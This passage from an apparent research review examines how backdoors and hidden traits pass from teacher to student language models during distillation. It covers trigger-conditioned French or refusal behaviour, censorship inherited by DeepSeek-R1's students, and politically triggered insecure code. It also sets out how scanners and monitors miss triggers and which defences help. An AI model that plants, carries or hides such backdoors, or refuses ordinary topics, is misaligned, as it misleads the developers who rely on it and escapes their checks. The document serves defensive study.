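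Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the backdoor passes less well as the number of trainable weights grows. This fits the results for animal preferences, which usually weakened at high ranks. It may not be the whole explanation, because a rank-1 addition is also very small but carried far less than the attention-only version. The choice of layers seems to matter too. In most of these comparisons, the researchers changed the teacher and the student together, so it is unclear which one's setup mattered.

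Even the weakest of the three main students reached 15.0%, far above 1.0%, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting LoRA to attention layers is not standard. Under the more common setting, this backdoor almost disappeared from the students' answers.

### The same backdoor through sampled text

Dubiński and colleagues also passed the backdoor on through text alone, but with a different teacher and a different kind of student. Their teacher was the original Qwen3.5-9B model with a steering vector added at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They trained the student on 4.5 million of the teacher's number lists, using rank-1 LoRA on all layers.

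This student first answered a question in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names from the teacher's training peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, when training ended. At that point the rates were almost the same for new female names (8.2%) and new wording (7.8%), and the student gave no French answers to prompts with male names or no name.

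The 17.0% peak comes from one student at its best checkpoint, so it is not comparable with the 23.5% average of three students at the end of training. According to the paper, the text dataset was 50 times as large as the one used for logit distillation. The difference in examples seen during training was smaller, because the logit students went through their 90,000 examples 16 times, for a total of 1.44 million. Text still appears to be a much slower channel, but it is hard to determine how much slower from these runs because the teacher and the LoRA settings also changed.

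The text experiment also shows that a conditional rule is compatible with the claim by Blank and colleagues that students learn a steering vector. In that experiment, a student learned a conditional rule from a teacher that differed from the original model only by a fixed vector. Although such a vector adds the same thing to every prompt, later layers can combine it with what they have already computed about the prompt, including whether it contains a female name. However, nobody has shown that the French students learned a vector.

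### Other complex traits

Two other experiments in the same paper suggest that subliminal learning can pass on more than simple preferences. In one, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary function that could not have been in any language model's earlier training data. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, with digits and related words removed from both.

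In the best result from three random networks, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The students for the other two networks explained 21% and 25%, slightly less than a linear formula did. When the researchers repeated the best case with sampled text instead of probabilities, the student learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

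In the other experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to tamper with a chess game's files in order to cheat. Students trained on the probabilities in its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

Neither trait is a backdoor, but the random-network task is useful here because it compares probabilities with text while keeping the teacher and the training settings the same, which the French experiments do not do.

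### An owl backdoor that lost its trigger

A small experiment posted on an online forum had a different outcome. Two researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with the word "mango". They had it answer ordinary instructions that did not contain "mango". After removing answers that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words such as "nocturnal", they trained four fresh copies of the same base model on the remaining answers. Two control students trained on answers from the original model.

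When asked for their favourite animal, the students of the backdoored teachers named owls more often than the controls did, even with no trigger in the prompt. Adding "mango" seemed to lower the rate. Eight other strings raised or lowered it with no obvious pattern, and "coconut" reduced it sharply. The students had weakly acquired the teachers' behaviour but not its dependence on the trigger.

This evidence is weak. Each student had only ten trials, one of them with "mango" and one with no added text, so the apparent effect of any single word could easily be noise. The teachers' backdoors were also poorly hidden. Several of the removed answers explicitly mentioned owls without the trigger, and the filter removed 3% to 5% of the backdoored teachers' answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the control teachers'.

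The teachers therefore had a mild interest in owls all the time, and subliminal learning is known to pass on preferences that are always active. The students may have inherited this constant interest rather than the backdoor. Since the data was ordinary text, they may also have learned from traces of owls that a word filter could not catch. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that more thorough data-level filtering also failed to stop a related effect, which could be made to depend on a password.

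The French teachers had a much sharper condition. They never answered in French without a female name, and their training data included male names as a contrast. This may be why their students learned the condition along with the behaviour, but no experiment has varied only the sharpness of the teacher's condition.

### Why refusal backdoors barely passed

Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer of their refusal backdoors through the text of number lists. They thought existing explanations of subliminal learning predicted this, but the French backdoor did transfer through such lists. The two sets of experiments differ in nearly every respect, as the table shows. The refusal figures are averages over four students and four triggers.

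| | French, probabilities | French, text | Refusal, probabilities | Refusal, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 90,000 | 4.5 million | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| What the student matched | 29 number tokens | Sampled tokens | 1,000 likeliest tokens | Sampled tokens |
| Weights trained | LoRA, attention only | LoRA, all layers | All | All |
| Trigger | Female names | Female names | Arbitrary words or numbers | Arbitrary words or numbers |
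| Behaviour with the trigger | 23.5% | 8.5% (peak 17.0%) | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Behaviour without it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Before distillation, the refusal students refused 2.2% of triggered prompts and 0.9% of clean ones.

The lack of a shared base model does not explain why the trigger failed to transfer through text. Half of the refusal students started from the same model as their teacher, and they refused 2.4% of triggered prompts before training on the text of number lists and 2.3% after.

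The French student that trained on text gave its first French answer only after about 3.4 million examples, more than 1,000 times the 3,000 lists that the refusal students had. On that evidence, 3,000 lists would have been far too few for either backdoor, so the refusal result is unsurprising.

However, the 3.4 million figure comes from tracking a single run, in which the amount of data and the length of training grew together. Feng and colleagues varied the number of lists for animal preferences, but nobody has trained otherwise identical backdoor students on different numbers of lists.

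The students may also have inherited some of the refusal backdoor without it showing in their answers. After the larger Qwen student trained on the text of number lists, its typical probability for each token of the planted refusal rose from 0.7% to 6% on triggered prompts. The probability did not change for the smaller Qwen student, which had a different base from its teacher. Subliminal learning would produce this pattern, but in the Gemma family the probability rose for both students. Without students of a clean teacher for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the backdoor.

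**Probabilities.** The use of probabilities is the only one of these differences that anyone has tested for a backdoor while holding the other conditions fixed. On the same 3,000 lists, the refusal students' rate rose from 2.1% with text to 9.9% with probabilities.

The extra refusals may not be subliminal, though. The 1,000 most likely tokens at a position in a number list can include words such as "I" or "Sorry", so the student may have been directly exposed to its teacher's tendency to refuse too readily. The French students had no comparable exposure to French words.

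Results from the smaller Qwen student give some support to this explanation. Averaged over the four triggers, logit distillation on number lists raised its refusal rate from 0.5% to 7.0% on triggered prompts and from 0.4% to 3.1% on clean ones. Subliminal learning seldom transfers traits between different base models. In Dubiński and colleagues' own test, a student with a different base model gained almost nothing from a teacher that was good at counting letters (9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for a control student). Repeating the refusal experiment with only number tokens would show whether the signal was in the numbers.

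The refusal students were trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. Animal preferences transferred under full fine-tuning only when the student was trained on far more lists than low-rank LoRA needed, and Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank training. If backdoors transfer as preferences do, full fine-tuning on 3,000 lists was close to the least favourable setting.

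The evidence on backdoors themselves covers only different forms of LoRA, since Dubiński and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning. But even ordinary LoRA on all layers nearly eliminated French answers, so full fine-tuning on the same 90,000 examples probably would have too.

**Type of trigger.** A language model already distinguishes female from male names, because choosing pronouns requires it. To learn the French backdoor, a student therefore only has to connect that distinction with writing in French, which it can already do. The student has no comparable representation of a made-up word or an arbitrary five-digit number as a special signal, and nothing in the number lists would help it form one, so such triggers should be harder to pass on.

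This argument is only plausible so far. All four refusal triggers were arbitrary words or numbers, or an arbitrary combination of common words, while the French experiments used only names, but the planted behaviours and the models also differed. The simplest test would be to give the French teachers a made-up trigger word and change nothing else. If the students then did not inherit the backdoor, the danger from number lists would be limited to conditions that a model already recognises, such as the sex of a named person or the topic of a question.

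## Distilling from open-weight reasoning models in practice

In the backdoor experiments, researchers poisoned their own teachers, and most used small models and short answers. In practice, developers often distil from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working, or trace, before they answer. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with downloadable weights in January 2025.

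### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most developers to run, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning other companies' models on about 800,000 examples, which included both reasoning traces and ordinary answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this data. Four of the six are based on Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

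| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The training data for these models included about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved partway through R1's training. The released R1 did not generate the data, although people usually say that the models were distilled from it. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Many of the other 200,000 examples came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model.

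R1 then went through another round of reinforcement learning, partly to make it more helpful and less harmful. Anything it learned only in that round could not have reached the students through this data. An auditor who tested the released R1 would therefore not be testing the model that wrote the students' reasoning examples.

### Which routes are open

The six students learned from text alone. Other developers can train students the same way without access to a teacher's probabilities, and those who use published traces don't have to run the teacher either. Public collections of traces range from about 1,000 examples to more than 100,000. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) used one collection from each end of this range.

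Whoever publishes a set of traces chooses both the prompts and the answers, so they could include triggered prompts with planted answers. Sumit and colleagues found that such examples can install a backdoor even when the teacher doesn't have one.

De Muri and colleagues describe logit distillation as the default method for open-weight models, but R1's students are a prominent exception. One obstacle to logit distillation is a mismatch between the teacher's and student's vocabularies. De Muri and colleagues chose a Llama student for their main experiments partly because it shared the teacher's vocabulary, whereas DeepSeek's models use a different vocabulary from Qwen's and Llama's.

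Storage is another obstacle to training on the teacher's token probabilities. R1's students trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, which take up roughly 17 gigabytes as plain text. Saving the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, as Mansurov and colleagues did, would take about 26 terabytes at six bytes per entry. A developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher during training, but that is expensive with a model of R1's size.

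| Practice | What the student receives | Shared base model | Likeliest route for a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on published traces | Text | Unlikely | Triggered prompts in the published data |
| Sampling answers from another laboratory's model | Text | Unlikely | Triggered prompts among the developer's own |
| Matching a model from the same family | Probabilities | Only if the two are the same size | Token probabilities, even on clean prompts |
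| Merging several experts on-policy | Scores on its own text | Usual | The teacher's scores on triggered prompts |

The risk from another laboratory's reasoning model therefore comes mainly from the prompts. When the prompts were clean and the student was trained only on text, the experiments found little or no transfer of rare triggers between different base models.

### What a long trace adds

Students trained on reasoning traces see far more text than students in the backdoor experiments did. Mansurov and colleagues' text experiments used 3,000 answers to Dolly questions. If each answer takes 150 tokens, that is 450,000 tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what R1's students had.

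How much more a student learns about a backdoor from a long trace depends on where the backdoor affects the teacher's writing. A planted refusal or a switch to French shows mainly in the opening words of a reply, so the student learns little more about it from a trace of 5,000 tokens than from an answer of 50. A bias in word choice can appear anywhere, so it has a hundred times as many chances to appear in the longer trace. Nobody seems to have directly compared distilling the same backdoored teacher through its full traces with distilling it through its final answers.

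Keeping only correct solutions removes some planted behaviours but not others. It would remove a teacher's refusal to solve a mathematics problem, but it would keep insecure code that gave the right output. A filter for mixed languages should catch some stray French.

A correct answer can also follow a poisoned trace. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) tested this by planting a backdoor only in the reasoning part of training examples, without a backdoored teacher. Getting the backdoor to reach the final answer was surprisingly hard. In some outputs the model adopted the planted logic and then reasoned its way out of it, and in most the answer did not follow from the reasoning. The paper's interpretation is that the planted reasoning weakened the trace's influence on the answer. This is reassuring for users who see only answers, but less so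 for those whose software acts on the reasoning.

Traces may teach a student something about how its teacher reasons. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. When the two models processed the same traces, they concentrated their attention on more of the same sentences than they had before the fine-tuning. The paper compared the Llama model only with itself before fine-tuning, so training on any model's long traces might have had a similar effect.

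### Political censorship in R1 and its students

R1 has a conditional behaviour that is easy to observe. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly about Chinese politics, that R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 skipped its reasoning on all of them, giving a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest. The topic alone does not trigger the censorship, because R1 summarised and translated articles on sensitive subjects without any sign of it.

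The six distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the same prompts, or about 15 to 30 prompts each. QwQ-32B, a Qwen team reasoning model that is not one of R1's six students, gave 13 clear refusals. The students' counts are barely higher, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the students inherited anything.

In one published answer to a question about Tiananmen Square, a distilled model's reasoning identified it as DeepSeek-R1, and its reply repeated R1's stock refusal word for word. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the distillation data.

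DeepSeek-V3 censored 13.4% of the prompts. Naseh and colleagues had selected prompts that R1 censored, so almost any other model would have scored lower than R1. But the gap may also mean that R1 learned much of its censorship late in training. If that happened after DeepSeek had generated the distillation data, it would help explain why the students censor so little.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found much more censorship in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, one of the same six students. They wrote the opening words of the model's reply to make it list topics it should not discuss. They then asked it to write six requests about each topic, and counted the topic as refused if the model failed to write or answer at least half of the requests. The distilled model refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political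 system, all of which the original Llama 3.3 model discussed.

The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the refusals came from DeepSeek's training. Their form is also good evidence, because in nearly every refusal the model closed its reasoning section immediately after opening it, as R1 does. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found the same behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which skipped its reasoning more often on politically sensitive prompts than on harmful or harmless ones. The behaviour therefore appears in students from two model families, neither of which shares a base model with R1.

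Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model refused whole topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the same model. The difference is hard to explain, but the phrasing of the prompts may matter. About 90% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts came from Reddit and Twitter posts, while Rager and colleagues used requests that the model itself wrote.

The software used to run the model may also affect the results. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer 97.86% of its censored prompts by writing the first words of its reasoning for it. A program that opened the reasoning section automatically might similarly hide refusals in a distilled model. Running both sets of prompts through the same software would test this.

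### How few censored answers it takes

Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily censorship passes through reasoning data. They took the public set of 1,000 examples, added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. They then asked it 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers in the data, the student censored 82.0% of its replies, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When they replaced the 10 answers with a single fixed refusal, the rate was 98.5%.

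By comparison, 60 triggered prompts among 3,000 had almost no effect on Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students. Those students were much smaller and had to learn an arbitrary pair of letters, whereas any language model already recognises Taiwan as a topic. The contrast fits the idea that a student learns a condition more easily when it already represents it.

As the number of censored answers in the training data rose, the student also censored more questions about other sensitive Chinese topics and answered more science questions without reasoning first. The rest of its training data consisted of reasoning problems, so it may have learned to give stock replies to political questions in general. The tests did not include ordinary questions about other countries' politics, which would have shown how narrowly the censorship applied.

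Benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem. Adding 30 censored answers lowered the student's score on 500 mathematics problems from 84.6% to 81.2%, which was still above the original model's 77.0%. It also slightly raised the student's scores on two other tests.

If 10 censored answers can have this much effect, the training data for R1's students probably contained very few censored answers on any one topic, or enough ordinary answers on the same topics to counteract them.

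### Code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a subtler effect. The security company gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and varied who the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without this detail, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%.

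The Tibet result may be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, and with that many, an 8-point difference is barely statistically significant. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions, so about six would be significant at the 5% level even if the wording made no difference. It reports significant effects for several politically sensitive groups and places, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it does not give a figure for each.

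R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning before refusing.

CrowdStrike says its findings largely hold for the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, often in a more extreme form, but it publishes no separate figures for it. If the effect on code security did pass to the student, the student probably did not simply copy it, because few coding problems in the distillation data would have mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that political training gave R1 negative associations with certain names, which affected its code. A student might acquire such associations from general answers and show the same side effect. Testing this would require the original Llama model's vulnerability rates on the same prompts.

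### Topics and planted triggers

These cases show topic-dependent behaviour, but they are not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. People raise these topics openly, and the behaviour shows in ordinary answers. A developer whose prompts include a question about Taiwan can read the teacher's reply and notice that something is wrong. This is much closer to the advertisements that Chaudhari and colleagues' models put in review summaries than to a secret trigger word.

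Ordinary explanations are also possible. CrowdStrike points out that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold official values, and it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a refusal developers intended from one the model generalised from other training data.

None of these studies reports a deliberately planted trigger in R1 or its distilled models. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the studies were unlikely to find a trigger such as a made-up word or an arbitrary number. Naseh and colleagues and CrowdStrike started from topics they already suspected, and Rager and colleagues' method depends on the model naming the topics itself.

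Models with planted triggers are available on public platforms. One of the six older Llama 2 teachers that De Muri and colleagues tested is on Hugging Face, uploaded by the researchers who built it. But it is a known research model, and its presence there does not show that anyone has hidden a trigger in a widely used reasoning model.

### Laboratory scale and real scale

The backdoor experiments differ from DeepSeek's distillation in ways that could push the results in either direction.

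| | Most backdoor experiments | R1's distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher size (parameters) | 1.7 to 9 billion | 671 billion |
| Student size (parameters) | 0.5 to 9 billion | 1.5 to 70 billion |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 90,000 | About 800,000 |
| Subject | General instructions | Three quarters mathematics and code |
| Selection of answers | Little or none | Correct solutions only, for reasoning |
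| Base model | Often shared, or from the same family | Different |

A student trained on a larger dataset is more likely to pick up a faint signal, as happened with Dubiński and colleagues' text student. The extra data also dilutes any triggered prompts, but this protects the student only if the proportion of triggered prompts matters more than their number.

Mathematics and code contain fewer of the words that an attacker might expect in general instructions. De Muri and colleagues chose the trigger for their French backdoor using Alpaca, and the backdoor transferred much more weakly to students trained on mathematics. An attacker who expects people to distil a reasoning model could instead choose words that are common in mathematics problems, although De Muri and colleagues had limited success with this.

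Mansurov and colleagues' larger students inherited more of the refusal backdoor, but each student had the same base model as its teacher, so this may not apply to a large student from another laboratory. It is also unclear whether a backdoor would be better hidden in a very large teacher, which might keep the triggered behaviour more separate from its other behaviour.

Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's should block most subliminal learning. It does not rule out the other routes, since De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from a Llama teacher to a Mistral student through logit distillation.

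### Students that become teachers

The laboratory experiments resemble practice more closely when distilled models are themselves used as teachers. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the teacher has 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion, much like the pairs in the backdoor experiments. Backdooring a teacher of that size takes far less computing power than backdooring R1, and an attacker could upload the result as an improved version of a popular distilled model.

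Repeated distillation can also produce a teacher and student with the same base model, which subliminal learning usually requires. R1 has a different base model from all six of its students, but a developer might use text from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to train a fresh copy of that student's base model.

The backdoor experiments stop after one student, so we can only infer what happens to a trigger over several generations. A behaviour that shows in ordinary answers could persist or even grow, since the student models in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments advertised more often than their teachers. A rare trigger should fade when each generation learns only from the text of clean answers, unless triggered prompts enter the data again.

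Developers who build on a student's weights instead of its text can inherit behaviour that their tests don't show. The search company Perplexity retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama student to remove its political censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the retrained model refused none of the sensitive topics they tested, but a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight still refused ten groups of them. The retraining had apparently suppressed the censorship without removing it completely. Perplexity's own service had been running the compressed version, a problem the company had fixed by April 8, 2025.

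Developers may not know all of a model's teachers. DeepSeek says it trained the base model for both V3 and R1 on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

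## How to test and clean a distilled model

Before distilling from somebody else's model, a developer can scan it for backdoors. Existing scanners find only some triggers, so a teacher that passes can still produce a backdoored student.

### Searching the teacher for a trigger

Models memorise part of their fine-tuning data, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for triggers in text it extracts from the model. It finds strings that recur in the memorised text and ranks them by their effect on the model's output probabilities and attention. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, so it could miss a condition like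 "any female name".

Trigger inversion starts with a target output and searches for a trigger that produces it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a version in which the scanner looks for a 10-token string that makes the model answer ordinary prompts with one particular 20-token text. It scores the model by the share of prompts on which the string works. This method suits a teacher that always refuses in the same words, but not a student that has learned to refuse in its own words.

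Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested several search methods on backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows what behavior the attacker wants, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no access to the training data. They argue that without that knowledge, a search would turn up endless harmless conditions that change any model's behavior, such as a request to answer in Spanish.

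| Search method | Planted triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Optimising a suffix with the model's gradients | 0% |
| The same, with a reward for disturbing the model's internal "refusal direction" | 0% |
| Measuring how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal | 42% |

The two optimisation methods did find strings that made the models comply, but these were general jailbreaks, not the planted triggers.

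Hughes and colleagues also tested candidate tokens one at a time, using a list of likely triggers plus 12,000 random tokens. For most models the planted trigger ranked near the top, but many other tokens worked too, and in one Qwen model the trigger ranked in the middle. Modern vocabularies have 100,000 tokens or more, so the random tokens cover at most about an eighth of one, and this search would usually miss a trigger that isn't on the list.

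It was easier to tell that something was wrong with these models. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of a cleanly fine-tuned model, and they were easier to jailbreak. But Hughes and colleagues warn that their backdoors were crude and a careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes another method, which trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on harmless text. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor, so the two models differ most on triggered prompts and on prompts with a similar meaning. The paper reports that this reveals hidden behaviour reliably. The method scores only the prompts that the tester supplies, so it should work better when the trigger is a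 topic, which a tester might come close to by chance, than when it is an arbitrary string.

### Recognising a trigger in use

A monitor that reads a model's internal activations may detect a triggered prompt even if nobody has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from controls in models that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They ranked a random triggered case above a random clean one more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%), and some of them needed no examples of the trigger.

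Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If ten prompts in a million were triggered, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 10,000 clean prompts.

### Why a clean scan does not clear the student

If a scanner misses many backdoors, a scan that finds nothing lowers the chance of a backdoor only slightly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a teacher has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that finds 42% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.058/(0.058 + 0.9), or about 6%.

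Even a perfect scan of the teacher would not rule out a backdoor in the student. Chen and colleagues built teachers whose backdoors were dormant until distillation. A student can also learn a backdoor from poisoned data when the teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added manipulated images containing a trigger to the data. A clean teacher already assigned these images to the attacker's chosen class, and the student learned to associate the trigger with that class. These experiments used image classifiers, but Sumit and colleagues' students also learned some backdoors without any teacher.

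### Choices during distillation

Training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities probably offers the best tradeoff between protection and performance. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, it stopped the refusal backdoor and didn't seem to hurt performance, since students trained on text gained about as much on the benchmarks as those trained on logits. The protection fails if the training data contains triggered prompts.

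Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's avoids most subliminal learning, but does not protect against planted answers that are visible in the text. It also makes distillation more difficult. The two models' vocabularies often differ, which makes it harder to match probabilities, and another model family's style may be harder for the student to imitate.

Screening prompts for unusual strings can help even if the screen misses some. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students learned an appended trigger from 150 triggered prompts but barely learned it from 60, so a screen that removed 70% of the 150 would have left 45, probably too few. But Fu and colleagues' on-policy students learned a backdoor from about 48 triggered prompts, so there is no general safety threshold here. A strict screen also removes legitimate code, names and foreign words, and it would miss a trigger that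 combines common words. Clipping the teacher's scores is another option for on-policy distillation, but Song and Zheng note that it only delays transfer.

Filtering the teacher's answers removes what a reader or classifier can recognise, such as repeated refusals or stray French. Anthropic warns that filtering may not remove subliminal signals, which don't depend on meaning. Paraphrasing doesn't help if the teacher does it, since Gisler and colleagues found that a biased teacher's preferences can pass to a student through faithful paraphrases. A second, trusted model could replace the teacher's wording, but the student would then learn from two models, and paraphrasing can introduce errors into a long mathematical solution.

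A developer can also analyse the data for hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that approximately recovered a teacher's system prompt from its number lists. It worked even on data that had hardly changed the students' preferences, so the data can reveal a trait that the student doesn't show. However, these teachers were given their traits by a system prompt, and a backdoor in the weights has no prompt to recover.

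### Describing the trait in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training data, then remove the prompt when the model is in use. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often still in capitals, when the instruction was removed. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt.

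They also tried this on a backdoor. The training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. A model trained on it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present. A prompt that named the trigger greatly reduced these answers, as did prompts that mentioned only "an unusual token". Prompts that described the behaviour without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

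One of the successful prompts did not describe the behaviour either, and mentioned only an unusual behaviour that depended on an unusual token. A developer who only suspects a backdoor could therefore use such a prompt, though it would not describe a trigger made of ordinary words or names. The test used poisoned examples, so it is relevant to distillation data that contains triggered prompts but not to a backdoor that passes through clean prompts.

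To protect against subliminal learning, an inoculation prompt has to name the trait. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 30,000 number lists from a teacher model that loved owls, after which it named owls about 25% of the time, up from about 10%. They report early signs that inoculation reduces this effect.

Inoculated traits can also return. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code while inoculating them against general malice, but the models became malicious again under the system prompt "You write secure code". Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated model may learn to show the trait only in certain contexts, which would be a kind of backdoor that nobody planted.

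### Comparing several sources

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that datasets from independent sources will teach the same skill but have different faults. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and have the copies write new training answers together. They then train a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, each token $v$ gets the lowest probability that any copy gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

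$$\pi_{\min}(v \mid c) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v \mid c)}{\sum_{u \in V} \min_i \pi_i(u \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $\pi_i$ is the distribution of copy $i$. Suppose one copy starts its answer with a planted word with probability 0.9 and with "The" with probability 0.05. A second copy gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.6. The minimum is then 0.001 for the planted word and 0.05 for "The". If we ignore all other tokens, the planted word's final probability is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%.

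A second version compares each copy's probability with the base model's. If the copies' probabilities all changed in the same direction, it applies the smallest change. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability.

In the first test, two sources taught the model to end with a joke, and each also taught it to begin with a different planted word. The student kept the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either planted word. In the second test, the planted faults were subliminal preferences for pandas and eagles. The student kept the joke in 86.2% of its answers and named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model.

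Narang and colleagues also combined a language-understanding task with harmful medical advice. Their students kept 86% to 88% accuracy on the task, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of medical answers. These results held even when three of the four sources contained the bad advice, because the rule requires all four to agree.

Requiring unanimity also has a drawback, since a skill can be lost if one source lacks it. When only three of four sources taught the joke, unanimity removed it completely, and a rule that required three sources restored it in 104 of 128 answers. In the medical test, however, the three-source rule allowed bad answers in 36 of 80 cases when three sources were bad.

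The developer needs to know which source each piece of data came from, but not what the trait is. The developer must also assume that more sources teach the skill than share any one fault. Ordinary distillation violates this assumption because one teacher writes all the data. Splitting that teacher's answers into separate sets wouldn't help, since a fault in the teacher would appear in every set. The method needs several independent teachers and a separate fine-tuned model for each.

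### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) address the case in which all the data comes from one teacher. They claim that every existing defence requires knowing the trait, which is too strong because consensus does not. They also object that consensus stops a model from expressing a trait but not from learning it. This objection applies to an earlier version of the method, which combined models as they answered, but the current version trains a new student.

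Their own method, STIFLE, uses the teacher's consistency. If the teacher loves owls, everything it writes should push a student slightly towards owls, whereas number lists, code and news summaries should each teach different skills. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on $m$ datasets from the teacher and records each change in the weights, $\Delta_j = \theta_j - \theta_0$. The method then looks for a direction in which all the changes agree:

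$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})^\top, \qquad \hat{u} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert \Sigma^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

$\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, $\Sigma$ measures how much the changes vary from dataset to dataset, and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated trait direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree. (There are far fewer datasets than weights, so the inverse covers only the directions that the changes span.)

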